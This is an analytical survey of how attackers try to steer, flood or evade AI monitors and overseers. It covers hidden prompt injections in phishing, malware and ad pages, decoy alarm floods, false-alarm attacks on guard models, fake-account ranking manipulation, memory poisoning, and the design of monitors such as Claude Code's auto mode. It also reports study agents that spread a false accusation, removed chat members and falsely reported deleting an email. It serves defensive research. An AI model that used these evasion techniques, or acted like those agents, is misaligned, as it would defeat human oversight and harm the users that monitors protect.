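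In August 2025, a phishing email warned Gmail users that their passwords were about to expire. Its plain-text version contained instructions to reason at great length and from many perspectives, which looks like a crude attempt at reasoning distraction. *New Gmail Phishing Attack Uses AI Prompt Injection to Evade Detection* (Cyber Security News, 2025) credits the discovery to a researcher named Anurag. Apostol (2025) reports in *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* that the researcher was unsure of the attacker's intent and thought the text could also be random filler or a false flag. Apostol mentions no test of the text on a model.

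Around the start of December 2025, the security company Koi reported that a package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, contained an unused line of text falsely claiming that the code was legitimate and had been tested. The package imitated a popular coding tool and stole passwords and keys from developers' computers. Koi does not know whether the line fooled any scanner.

The package had nearly 17,000 downloads, and no vulnerability database had flagged its latest version. The databases had listed an older version in February 2024 and never updated the entry, and npm had not removed the package. These facts explain the downloads and the missing flag more simply than the planted text does.

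### A scam page aimed at advertisement reviewers

Unit 42 first reported its advertising case in December 2025 and described it in detail the following March. A scam page sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its code contained hidden text with commands to approve the advertisement and a claim that a compliance team had already approved it. The text was apparently meant for an AI system that decides which advertisements a platform will accept.

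Unit 42 counted 24 attempts by the scammers on a single page, using different hiding places, encodings and languages, presumably so that at least one would get past any filter. The page's code labelled the methods as numbered layers, which makes the page look partly like an experiment.

In a heading, Unit 42 calls the case the first real-world "bypass" of AI advertisement review, but it writes in the text below that it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working against a deployed system. The second statement is more reliable.

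### Newsletters and fiction in phishing emails

On 5 May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott of the email security company Sublime Security described two phishing emails that contained harmless hidden text but no instructions to a model. One was a fake cloud-storage warning with the text of a genuine Adidas newsletter hidden in it. The other posed as a health insurance notice and hid a scene from a romance novel. The sender apparently hoped that a filter would weigh all the harmless text against the suspicious link and conclude that the email was safe.

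Sublime's filter caught both emails because of other signs, such as suspicious links and senders who had never written to the recipient before. Wescott, a threat detection engineer, told IT Brew, "We did not see it work". Bertiger and Wescott still think hidden text could succeed if it is rich enough and the other signs are weak.

The senders may not have had language models in mind. Spammers padded emails with harmless words to confuse statistical filters long before language models existed. Sublime's AI analyst described the romance text as a way to evade "spam filters", which could mean statistical filters or ones that use language models.

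### Malware that tries to stop the analysis

The best evidence of an effect comes from June 2026, when Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through software packages, included a file that opened with text about weapons. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) explains that the text is there to set off a guardrail, not to claim that the file is safe. A guardrail is a separate safety layer that blocks a model's response when the input or output looks dangerous. If the scanning software treats the missing response as "nothing found", the malware gets through.

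Cohen, a researcher at the software security company JFrog, gave the file to several AI products. Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis in every setup. Gemini's guardrail blocked it when Cohen used the programming interface, but the Gemini chatbot identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen model identified both the malware and the planted text. In some blocked cases, the model had begun to describe the suspicious code before the guardrail replaced its answer with a refusal.

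Products that people use therefore failed when given text from a real attack. But Cohen doesn't describe a test with the text removed, and some guardrails might have reacted to the malware itself. These were also JFrog's own tests, so they don't show that any victim's scanner let the file through.

*Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an analysis of similar text about nuclear and biological weapons. According to that analysis, embedding such text mainly threatens simple systems that run a language model first, and conventional detection methods still work because they don't depend on the model's answer.

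Later that month, SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) described Mac malware that it attributes with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea. The malware contains 38 fake system messages about expired credentials, full disks and repeated failures. They imitate the format an AI analysis tool might use for its own messages, apparently to get the model to treat its session as broken and stop.

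SentinelLABS reports no test of whether the fake messages work. The conventional scanners on VirusTotal had not detected the program when the report came out, but that isn't evidence either way, because the messages can affect only a language model.

### Fake browser data and inbox assistants

On 25 June 2026, Sublime reported a different type of phishing email in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026). It contained a fake document-sharing notice, followed by a long blank space and a block of small grey text. The text was made to look like data about the user's open browser tabs, and part of it was in the first person, as if an AI assistant had written it. Scholten and Filar believe the aim was to make a scanner examine the fake tab and overlook the phishing link. Sublime's filter flagged the emails anyway.

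Scholten and Filar acknowledge that the fake data could have had other uses, such as tracking which phishing kit had produced the email. The text may also have been included by accident, since it breaks off mid-sentence and reads like a browser assistant's background instructions. The sender may have used such an assistant to draft the email and copied too much.

In July, the security company Zscaler reported two campaigns aimed at AI agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how Zscaler tested its own agent on the attackers' pages with 26 models. In one campaign, four models made a fraudulent payment. The other campaign's page imitated a cryptocurrency service. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly judged it to be genuine, but no model did so when it also had the real site for comparison. The payments were hijacking, but judging whether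 a site is genuine is close to an overseer's task, and the result suggests that a trusted reference can matter more than the choice of model.

A phishing campaign reported in October 2026 targeted a person and an AI assistant with the same email. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the research, which the security company Barracuda published on 7 October. The email looked like internal correspondence and had a password-protected attachment for the person to open. It also contained hidden instructions that could make an assistant summarising the inbox present the email as legitimate or urgent. Such a summary influences what the user notices, although an inbox assistant is not quite an overseer.

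Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to list changing a supplier's payment details as an urgent task in its summary. This closely resembles the fraudulent invoice example, except that the planted text adds a false item to the report instead of removing a true one. Mascellino reports no evidence that either email deceived an assistant, and Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

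### How common it is

The only good prevalence figures come from academic research on web pages. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts, using part of a public web archive from October 2025. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then checked the matches to exclude pages that only discussed prompt injection. They confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about 8 pages and 11 hosts per million.

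Few of these instructions related to overseers. Site operators had placed 80.6% of them, often to keep AI companies from copying their content, and only 1.8% came from users' comments and posts. Examples from two other search services brought the total to 15,387. Of these, 48 promoted a candidate to AI systems that screen job applicants, the category that most clearly involves an overseer.

The instructions also rarely worked. In 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages, compliance was highest, at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. It was 0.2% to 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure.

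However, the search could find only text that resembled known commands, so it would have missed the hidden newsletter, the romance scene and most false assurances. The search terms also partly explain why 99% of the instructions it found tried to replace the model's task.

The figures for email are much harder to interpret because the sources don't say how many emails they checked. Wescott told IT Brew that Sublime had seen "a few dozen" unique cases of hidden filler text in one week. Bertiger and Wescott say that the familiar kind of injected command makes up less than 1% of what they see. *A Million Phishing Emails Are Hiding Behind Invisible Text* (2026), from the security company Secure.com, reports more than a million phishing emails with invisible text since April, which could be a large or tiny share of all phishing.

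Unit 42 says 9.5% of the attacker aims in its data involved getting past AI content moderation. It doesn't give the total number of cases, so this could be a handful of pages or thousands.

### How far to trust the reports

Most of these reports come from companies that sell defences. These companies benefit from showing that the threat is real and that their products stop it, and they have little reason to publish attacks that got through. The lack of published successes is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The companies' admissions are more credible, since Check Point could have left out the failed tests and Sublime could have implied that the padding worked.

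Published examples can also leave out missed attacks even when a company reports honestly. Suppose a filter receives 1,000 phishing emails with hidden text and misses 100. The company can study the 900 it caught, but the other 100 look like ordinary mail in its records unless someone reports them. If no one does, readers can't tell from the company's published examples whether the filter missed 100 attacks or none.

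Even a missed email would not prove that the hidden text caused the miss. None of the company reports on real attacks describes running the same email or file again without that text.

News coverage often reports attempts as successes. Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams* is about emails that Sublime's filter caught. IT Brew wrote that one of them contained a whole romance novel, but the text Sublime published is a single short scene. The OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, states as fact that the Mac malware makes AI tools misread files or abort their analysis. SentinelLABS had described only what the malware was designed to do. Anyone counting incidents from such a database would count some attempts as harm.

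The known cases are also probably cruder than the attacks that would work best. Analysts notice a command to a model, or a newsletter in the wrong place, because it looks odd. In the code review experiments, the most successful text was a plausible description tailored to the change, which a keyword search or an analyst looking for strange text would probably miss.

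## Can false alarms or fake accounts crowd out what matters?

False alarms can crowd out a harmful item even when the overseer flags it correctly, because people can review only so many alarms. Fake accounts can also crowd out an item by pushing it down a feed. Around 2001, security researchers built tools to flood intrusion detectors with false alarms, and more recent experiments have made AI safeguards flag harmless requests. Nearly all the evidence on fake accounts and planted memories comes from studies of agents, so their effect on overseers is mostly inferred.

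### A worked example

Suppose an overseer checks 10,000 agent actions a day, and one of them is harmful. The overseer flags harmful actions 90% of the time and also raises 40 false alarms a day. The company's staff can review 50 alarms a day, so they review every alarm and have a 90% chance of seeing the harmful action.

An attacker now adds 200 harmless decoys that all trigger alarms. If the overseer flags the harmful action, it is one of 241 alarms. The staff pick 50 at random, so the probability that they review it is

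0.90 × 50/241 ≈ 0.19.

More generally, if the detection rate is *d*, the number of possible reviews is *R*, and there are *F* ordinary false alarms and *D* decoys, the probability is

*d* × min(1, *R* / (1 + *F* + *D*)).

| Situation | Alarms to review, if the harmful action is flagged | Reviews available | Probability that a person reviews the harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 41 | 50 | 0.90 |
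| 200 decoys | 241 | 50 | 0.19 |
| 200 decoys, twice the staff | 241 | 100 | 0.37 |
| 200 decoys, grouped into 5 clusters | 46 | 50 | 0.90 |

The overseer is as accurate as before and reaches the same verdict on the harmful action, so a test of the overseer alone would miss the problem. Grouping similar alarms helps much more than doubling the staff, because the staff can deal with each group in one review.

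The example assumes that the staff choose alarms at random. If they start with the most severe, decoys that look more severe than the harmful action could keep the staff from reviewing it at all, while milder decoys would have no effect.

Grouping can also make the harmful action harder to find. An attacker could make it resemble the decoys, so that it joins a cluster of 40. If a reviewer then opens one item at random from each cluster, the probability of finding the harmful action is 0.90 × 1/41, or about 0.02, which is much lower than without grouping.

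### Flooding intrusion detectors

An intrusion detector monitors network traffic and raises an alarm when it detects signs of an attack. In 2001, many detectors looked for signatures, which are patterns typical of known attacks. The signatures used by Snort, a popular open-source detector, were public, so anyone could find out what would trigger an alarm.

A tool called Stick exploited this by generating traffic that matched the signatures. Its author, Giovanni, described the target in *Fun with Packets* as "the human processes that support intrusion detection". Giovanni argued that organisations hire just enough people to handle a normal number of alarms, so a flood leaves them unable to find the real attack. Stick could trigger more than 450 alarms in two seconds. *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Tedesco and Aickelin, 2013) reports that the FBI issued a warning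 about Stick in March 2001, before the tool was released.

Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001), in *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, built a similar tool that could imitate almost all of Snort's signatures. They expected competent administrators to recognise a flood like Stick's and were more concerned about quieter attacks. In one, the attacker repeats a harmless activity until the administrator marks it as a false alarm, then uses the same activity in a real attack. This exploits the same weakness as the clustering example. They found it hard to say whether anyone was already using such attacks.

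Snort's developers responded by making the detector track connections, so it could ignore traffic that didn't belong to one. An attacker then had to send at least three messages per alarm and find a machine on the target's network that would reply. This made flooding harder but didn't stop it, since some kinds of traffic don't use connections.

Tedesco and Aickelin tried limiting the rate of alarms instead. Their filter allowed a burst of ten alarms of one type, then one per second, and dropped the rest. On a recording of a real flood, it cut the alarms from 300,299 to 109. A filter like this can also drop a genuine alarm of the same type, so they proposed storing the first alarm in a run along with a count of the repeats. They calculated that this record, including the time of each repeat, would take 755 kilobytes instead of 472,193.

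The second method keeps all the information if the alarms are identical. But attackers can vary the details, and Stick already used random source addresses. Tedesco and Aickelin suggested recording only the differences between alarms, but this works less well the more the alarms' content varies.

### Why a low false-alarm rate may still be too high

Reviewers can lose trust in an alarm system even if nobody is attacking it. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions affect ten records each, so the chance that a given record belongs to an intrusion, P(*I*), is 20 in a million. By Bayes' theorem, the share of alarms that are genuine is

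P(*I* | alarm) = P(*I*) P(alarm | *I*) / [P(*I*) P(alarm | *I*) + P(not *I*) P(alarm | not *I*)].

Suppose the detector catches every intrusion. If it raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it raises a false alarm on one in 1,000, which is still a low rate, only about 2% are real, because harmless records vastly outnumber intrusions.

In the worked example, about 2% of alarms are genuine even before the attacker adds decoys. Axelsson thought that at this level "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". The figure of 0.90 is optimistic, then, since it holds only if staff examine the fiftieth alarm as carefully as the first. But Axelsson had no experiments on security staff to draw on and relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills.

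The false-alarm rate also depends heavily on the type of text a detector scans. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested prompt-injection detectors on harmless text. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of the tool outputs from one agent benchmark and 66.9% from another. Some other detectors flagged fewer than 1% of the tool outputs from either benchmark.

At a false-alarm rate of 30%, the overseer in the example would raise about 3,000 false alarms a day, and staff would have only about a 1.5% chance of reviewing the harmful action. An operator who had tested the detector only on emails wouldn't expect this.

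### Making an AI safeguard raise false alarms

In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) added short pieces of text to harmless requests, such as mathematics and programming questions, to make AI safeguards reject them. The safeguards were either guard classifiers or chatbots' own refusals. Most research on attacking safeguards instead tries to get harmful content past them.

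The table gives the share of harmless requests that the safeguard rejected. An attacker with access to the model's weights can calculate which changes to the text will work best. Without the weights, the attacker has to try changes and watch the responses.

| Safeguard | Attacker has the weights | Rejected, text at the end | Rejected, text at a random position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Yes | 98.8% | 83.5% |
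| Llama Guard 3 | No | 85.1% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | No | 15.5% | 12.0% |

The text was usually no more than about 40 characters. It didn't need obviously harmful words, since a version that avoided a list of toxic words still worked 97.6% of the time against Llama Guard 3 when the attacker had the model's weights. Text developed against Llama Guard 3 worked on GPT-4o only 0.7% of the time.

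Zhang, Xiong and Mao suggest that GPT-4o resisted because it reasons before answering. This is doubtful because GPT-4o normally answers without a separate reasoning stage. GPT-4o was also acting as a chatbot that refuses requests, while Llama Guard is a classifier that labels them, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

Two existing defences lowered the attack's success rate but made the safeguards nearly useless. The safeguards then detected less than 30% of unsafe requests and wrongly flagged more than 10% of ordinary ones.

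In these tests, the attacker had to get text into the user's prompt template, for example by tampering with a file on the user's computer or persuading the user to adopt a bad template. A later attack is easier for a stranger to carry out. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered harmless images in ways people can't see. An attacker could post such images online and wait for users to include them in their requests. The images triggered false alarms in 78% to 84% of attempts across four guard models, whatever the user asked. The attacker also needed the guard model's weights, which are public for some models.

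Ordinary words can also set off some guard models. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guards on harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injections. IBM's Granite guard wrongly flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three, while two other guards flagged none. An attacker might need only such words to flood a sensitive guard's queue with false alarms.

Better training data can reduce false alarms. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied small classifiers that read a model's internal state and send suspicious tool outputs to a slower check. The standard versions flagged 92% to 98% of harmless texts formatted to look like injections. Adding such texts to the training data cut this to between 3% and 16%. The retrained classifiers caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled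 the agent, up from 91%. In applications not included in the training data, false alarms stayed low, but detection varied by model.

A flood of false alarms therefore looks feasible. But Zhang, Xiong and Mao, like Shi and colleagues, set out to block legitimate requests, which harms users directly. Crowding out a harmful item would also require a review queue with limited capacity, which neither group tested. Shi and colleagues also warn that frustrated users may turn the safeguard off.

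### Fake accounts, votes and repeated posts

An agent that browses a social site normally reads the posts the site shows first. An AI moderator may focus on posts that are popular or that many users have reported. Both selections depend on what accounts do, so a person with many fake accounts, which researchers call Sybils, can influence what the agent and the moderator see.

Fake accounts can vote a post up the ranking or fill the available space with copies of it. If an agent reads the first 20 posts and 15 of them come from one attacker, everyone else shares five places. A warning about a scam could remain on the site unchanged, but the agent would never read it.

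Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026, suggests how this could happen. It ranks posts by votes, but *Form Without Function* (2026) found that 53.9% of posts received no upvotes, so a single upvote was enough to lift a post above more than half of the others. Reaching the top was much harder, as *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts took about 97% of all upvotes. Agents hardly ever voted posts down, so little would push a bad post back down once it had a few early upvotes.

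Some accounts tried to manipulate the site. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes two apparent spam campaigns that produced 7,179 posts. It also describes a post that urged agents to cast three upvotes immediately. If agents obey such a post, the attacker gains votes without creating accounts to cast them.

Repeated posts were common too. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) covered about half of the posts from Moltbook's first 12 days and found that 32.9% were duplicates. According to *Agents in the Wild* (2026), 136 differently named accounts published the same post 2,411 times. The copies took up space but won few votes, with an average score of only 1.3. The post was a command to create cryptocurrency tokens, and whoever posted it may not have cared whether anyone read it.

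Much of this activity was probably careless or commercial. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) concludes that the site is mostly a source of low-quality text, with rarer risks such as leaked passwords and keys.

Software can easily group identical posts, but grouping the accounts behind them is harder. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011) studied fake accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network. More than 70% of them had no links to other fake accounts, so a method that looked for tightly connected groups would have missed them. A language model can now word each post differently, which makes it harder to group posts by their text.

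None of these studies tested an overseer. An overseer would presumably miss the same posts as an agent if it read the same ranked feed, but not if it checked every post. Letting an overseer treat agreement between accounts as evidence would also be risky, because the accounts might all belong to one person.

### Rumours and shared mistakes among agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of how false information spreads between agents. In the study, AI agents had email accounts, long-term memory and access to a group chat, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave.

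In a follow-up to the main study, a researcher posed as an agent's owner and accused an invented person of planning violence. The agent emailed the accusation to its entire contact list and tried to post it on Moltbook, but the post failed because of an unrelated account suspension. An overseer that searched its email for this person could have found several copies of the accusation, all from the same source, and mistaken them for independent reports, though nobody tested this.

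Agreement between agents was also misleading in a test where they appeared to do well. A researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both agents rejected the claim, which was false. But they checked it by asking the chat account that might have been compromised, and treated each other's agreement as extra confirmation. They would probably have reached the same conclusion if the claim had been true. Two overseers that rely on the same source could make the same mistake.

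Sharing information sometimes helped. One agent warned another that a researcher was making the same suspicious request to both of them, and the two agreed to be more cautious. The agents also refused to pass on several disguised malicious messages. These are individual cases, and Shapira and colleagues did not estimate how often each outcome occurs.

### Planted text that comes back later

Planted text can outlast the page or email that contained it. In another case from *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded an agent to help write rules for the group chat. The agent saved a link to the rules in its memory, but the researcher could still edit them. The researcher later added a list of banned members, and the agent removed those members from the chat. It also gave the link to another agent without being asked. Someone who checked the rules when the agent first saved the link would have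 found nothing wrong.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured a similar attack on AI assistants. The attacker can add text to a document that the user gives the assistant, but has no access to its memory or to later conversations. The attack has to succeed at three stages:

1. The assistant stores a false memory about the user.
2. The memory system retrieves it in a later conversation.
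3. The assistant acts on it.

Success at the first stage varied widely. When models managed their own memories, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false memories about matters such as the user's preferences and 91.5% of those meant to change how an agent acts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% of the first kind and 6.5% of the second.

At the second stage, retrieval depended mostly on the topic. A separate model selected which memories were relevant. It retrieved 94% to 98% of the memories meant to change an agent's actions when the new task was related, and 13% to 18% when it wasn't. Once the system had retrieved a memory for a related task, the agent acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. The paper highlights this last range, but it excludes attacks that failed at the earlier stages. Across all three stages, the attack succeeded 3% to 66% of the time on related agent tasks.

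The researchers also tried some attacks on the public versions of ChatGPT and Claude, which each stored 24 of 25 false memories. The researchers had chosen attacks that had already worked, so these numbers shouldn't be read as typical success rates.

Pulipaka and colleagues did not test overseers. An overseer that starts afresh for each case would not have this problem, but one that keeps notes between cases might. In the invoice example, a fraudster could send a harmless-looking document in March stating that the supplier was changing banks. If the overseer stored this as a fact, its memory system would be most likely to retrieve it when the fraudulent invoice arrived in June, because both are about the same subject. The June email would then not need to contain any planted text.

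It is hard to say when an operator should check for such text. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) studied planted instructions that stay inactive until triggered. By the time one is triggered, it is part of the conversation history, which the model treats as more reliable than a web page, so the paper argues for checking content when it first arrives. But *Utility Under Attack* (2026) points out that a plainly worded false memory looks exactly like a true one. A scanner might catch an instruction to store something, but it cannot tell from the text alone whether the supplier has changed banks.

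Instructions not to store memories from outside documents helped some models a lot, but attackers could adapt. With the strongest set of instructions, Kimi K2.6 stored 6.2% of the false memories about preferences and similar matters. When the attacker revised the text to get around those instructions, Kimi K2.6 stored 64.6%.

### The people who review the alarms

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, reports that security analysts cope with constant alarms by suppressing whole types of alert, skimming by severity and relying too heavily on the severity scores their tools assign. An attacker could exploit any of these habits. For instance, a flood of false alarms might lead analysts to suppress an entire type of alert, and they could leave it suppressed long after the flood had ended.

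*RADAMS* (2021) proposes a system for such floods that selects alerts according to a model of operators' attention. In the worked example, the staff could get 30 well-chosen alarms that they have time to investigate, instead of 50 that they only skim. The gain would depend on how well the system chose, and an attacker who learned its rules could design decoys that it would select.

An AI summary saves time, but a person who approves it without checking also accepts its omissions. The Claude Code users who stopped looking closely at permission prompts showed similar carelessness, although they were approving individual actions rather than summaries.

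*Agents of Chaos* describes an agent that reported it had deleted a confidential email. Its owner caught the error by looking in the mailbox, where the email still was. To measure how often people would miss such an error, a researcher could give reviewers summaries with known omissions and record how many reviewers open the original.

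## What should an overseer be shown?

An overseer should probably see the user's request, the exact action and a few relevant facts from sources that outsiders can't edit, with as little third-party text as possible. Text that an overseer never sees can't steer it directly, but that text is sometimes the only sign that an action is harmful. Companies handle this trade-off in different ways, and little research compares their designs on the same attacks. The best evidence comes from code reviewers and from agents that read forged records. Companies have also published some data on overseers that approve agents' actions.

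### The trade-off in one payment

In the fraudulent invoice example, an overseer that reads the whole record can compare the new bank account with the one on last month's invoice. But it also reads the false assurance, which may persuade it to approve the payment.

Another overseer receives only the user's request to pay this month's bills and the proposed transfer of $18,400. It doesn't see the false assurance, but it doesn't see the old account number either. The transfer looks like one of the bills the user asked the agent to pay, so the overseer approves it.

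In the earlier notation, the restricted overseer's output is M(*a*), which does not include the third-party text *c*, so nobody can steer it by changing *c*. But *a* is the same whether the supplier really changed banks or a fraudster wrote the email. The overseer has to treat both cases alike, so it either lets the fraud through or blocks a legitimate bill.

A better design is M(*a*, *t*), where *t* is facts the third party can't write, such as the account number in the company's own supplier list. Often no such facts are available, so the operator has to decide how much outside text to show the overseer and in what form.

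| What the overseer receives | What a third party can still influence | What the overseer may be unable to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the action | Very little directly | Whether the account belongs to the supplier |
| The record without explanations or comments | The text that remains | Whether the supplier gave honest notice of a change |
| The whole record, labelled by source | Everything, if the model ignores or misreads the labels | Very little |
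| Facts in fixed fields | The values in the fields | Anything that has no field |
| One short segment at a time | The verdict on any segment with planted text | Conflicts between segments |

### Showing only the request and the action

In Claude Code's auto mode, an overseer approves or blocks actions in the user's place. It mainly sees what the user wrote and what the agent is trying to do. Anthropic withholds tool outputs from the overseer. It also withholds the agent's own messages, so that the agent can't talk the overseer into a bad decision.

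This is often enough. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address, and the agent tries to. The overseer never sees the file, but it can see that the user didn't ask the agent to send passwords anywhere.

When a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the overseer can't tell whether the agent found that name in a search or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for protection against planted text, and has the overseer block actions whose target the user may not have intended.

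Sometimes the agent can supply the missing fact by making the action more explicit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the overseer blocks a command that deletes a whole folder if the command identifies the folder with a variable whose value the overseer can't see. The agent can then rerun the command with the folder's full name.

The documentation also says that the overseer receives CLAUDE.md, a file of standing guidance for the agent. A project that let outsiders edit this file would give them a way to influence the overseer. These details apply when Claude Code itself requests the checks, but in many sessions Anthropic's server now reviews the actions instead.

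Anthropic tested other views before choosing this one. Adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs made the overseer worse at catching real cases of an agent going beyond its instructions. When the overseer saw only the agent's actions, it caught the most cases but also blocked things users had plainly asked for. The test set had only 52 cases. OpenAI found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that monitors did much better when they saw an agent's reasoning, but the two companies tested different monitors on different tasks, so neither result settles which view is best in general.

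The finished overseer missed 17% of the 52 cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it recognised the danger but mistook something the user said for consent, so showing it more third-party text would not obviously have helped.

A larger experiment shows that a restricted view can work well when an action is obviously dangerous. Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. A transfer to the wrong bank account would be harder to catch, because nothing in the action itself looks dangerous.

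Anthropic also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test attacks that use planted instructions. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% had succeeded on average without it, so the overseer had almost no successful attacks to prevent. Codex's overseer, which does receive tool outputs, cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. Because the agents differed so much, these results do not show which overseer is shown the more useful information.

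Google's User Alignment Critic for Chrome checks each step after the agent plans it. Parker acknowledges that the critic "has less context" but argues that its job is simpler because it only approves or rejects an action. When the critic rejects an action, it sends the agent feedback, and the agent can return control to the user after repeated failures.

*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) says that in August 2026 the critic still saw only metadata about the proposed action. Neither Parker nor Berschadski gives the critic's error rates or lists what the metadata includes. Berschadski suggests, among other uses, having an agent collect and reconcile invoices for a finance team. A critic that can't see the invoices is unlikely to notice a changed account number. Chrome partly makes up for this by asking the user before it completes a financial transaction, but the user then has to notice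 the change.

Planted text can also reach a monitor through the agent's own output, so a restricted view reduces exposure without ending it.

### A blocked clean-up

In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code to run malicious code despite auto mode. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) reports Rehberger's claim that the attack worked 80% of the time. In a few runs, the agent noticed the malicious process and tried to stop it, but auto mode, the overseer that had allowed the process to start, denied the command.

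Willison later added that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the agent never followed malicious instructions from a website. It is a useful example of what can go wrong when an overseer has too little information, but it is not evidence of attention steering.

Willison does not explain why auto mode denied the command, but its design suggests that the overseer lacked context. The agent probably discovered the problem from tool outputs and described it in its own messages, and the overseer receives neither. Without them, stopping a process that the user had never mentioned could look like sabotage. Anthropic's examples of auto mode's successes include stopping an agent from killing a large number of processes.

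Anthropic warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the overseer might allow a risky action if it didn't know enough about the user's systems, and might sometimes block a harmless one. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative" and described the overseer as a best-effort classifier. On this view, the real security boundary comes from isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and restricting its network access.

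### Adding facts that outsiders can't write

Anthropic has since given the overseer more information without restoring the tool outputs. Third parties normally don't write any of this information. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and reports the result to the overseer. It also checks whether code is about to go to a public, private or trusted destination. Operators can list the repositories, storage and web domains that their organisation trusts.

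Operators can also attach their own notes to a tool's output for the overseer to read. This could solve the "job abc123" problem if a program looked up the job's owner and put the name in a note. But an operator who copied part of a web page into the note would undo the protection.

Some evidence suggests that the extra facts help. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, added synthetic attacks to records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of attacks that the overseer had missed. Anthropic responded mainly by adding facts about the repository and rules for handling data. Apollo then retested the overseer, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The overseer's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, it caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Because Anthropic added the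 facts and the rules together, their separate effects can't be determined from this test.

This and the earlier finding that tool outputs made the overseer worse suggest that the source of extra information matters more than the amount. In the invoice example, a program could look up the supplier's account and report to the overseer that the transfer doesn't match it. This would work only if an email couldn't get the supplier list changed too.

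### Removing comments that the code can't confirm

Code reviewers do better against tailored descriptions when someone deletes the text around the code, as the pull-request experiments showed. But Wu and Nita-Rotaru reject deleting every comment, because earlier research found that comments help AI tools detect vulnerabilities. They tested four less drastic defences:

1. Tell the detector to treat all comments as untrusted.
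2. Also tell it to analyse the code first, and to change its verdict only if it finds a real mistake in that analysis.
3. Analyse the code without comments in a separate call, then give the detector this analysis along with the commented code.
4. Have another model remove every comment that the visible code can't confirm, before the detector reads anything.

The tests used four detectors and 125 pieces of code, each with a fault that could crash the program. OpenVul and VulnLLM-R are small models trained to find vulnerabilities, Vul-RAG compares code with past vulnerabilities, and VulTrial has several models debate the verdict. The table shows how often false comments hid a fault that the detector had found without them. The attacker could revise the comments five times, except in the last row.

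| Defence | OpenVul | VulnLLM-R | Vul-RAG | VulTrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 91.2% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Told to distrust comments | 93.9% | 93.8% | 42.3% | 99.0% |
| Told to analyse the code first | 91.3% | 92.9% | 48.6% | 100% |
| Separate analysis without comments | 49.6% | 0% | 49.5% | 96.2% |
| Unconfirmed comments removed | 2.5% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

Telling the four detectors to distrust comments made almost no difference for three of them. The detectors often acknowledged that a comment was untrusted and cited the instruction, yet some later repeated the comment's claim as fact.

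The separate analysis protected VulnLLM-R completely and halved the attacker's success against OpenVul. It barely helped VulTrial, because the models that debated the verdict could still read the comments and overrule the clean analysis. For Vul-RAG, the simple instruction did slightly better than the separate analysis. The separate analysis was better overall, but its benefit depended on whether later steps kept its result.

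The last row, where removing unconfirmed comments looks best by far, measures something different from the other rows. Wu and Nita-Rotaru ran the filter on the final version of each comment from the earlier attack, so the attacker had no chance to revise the comments to get past it. An attacker who could revise them would probably do better.

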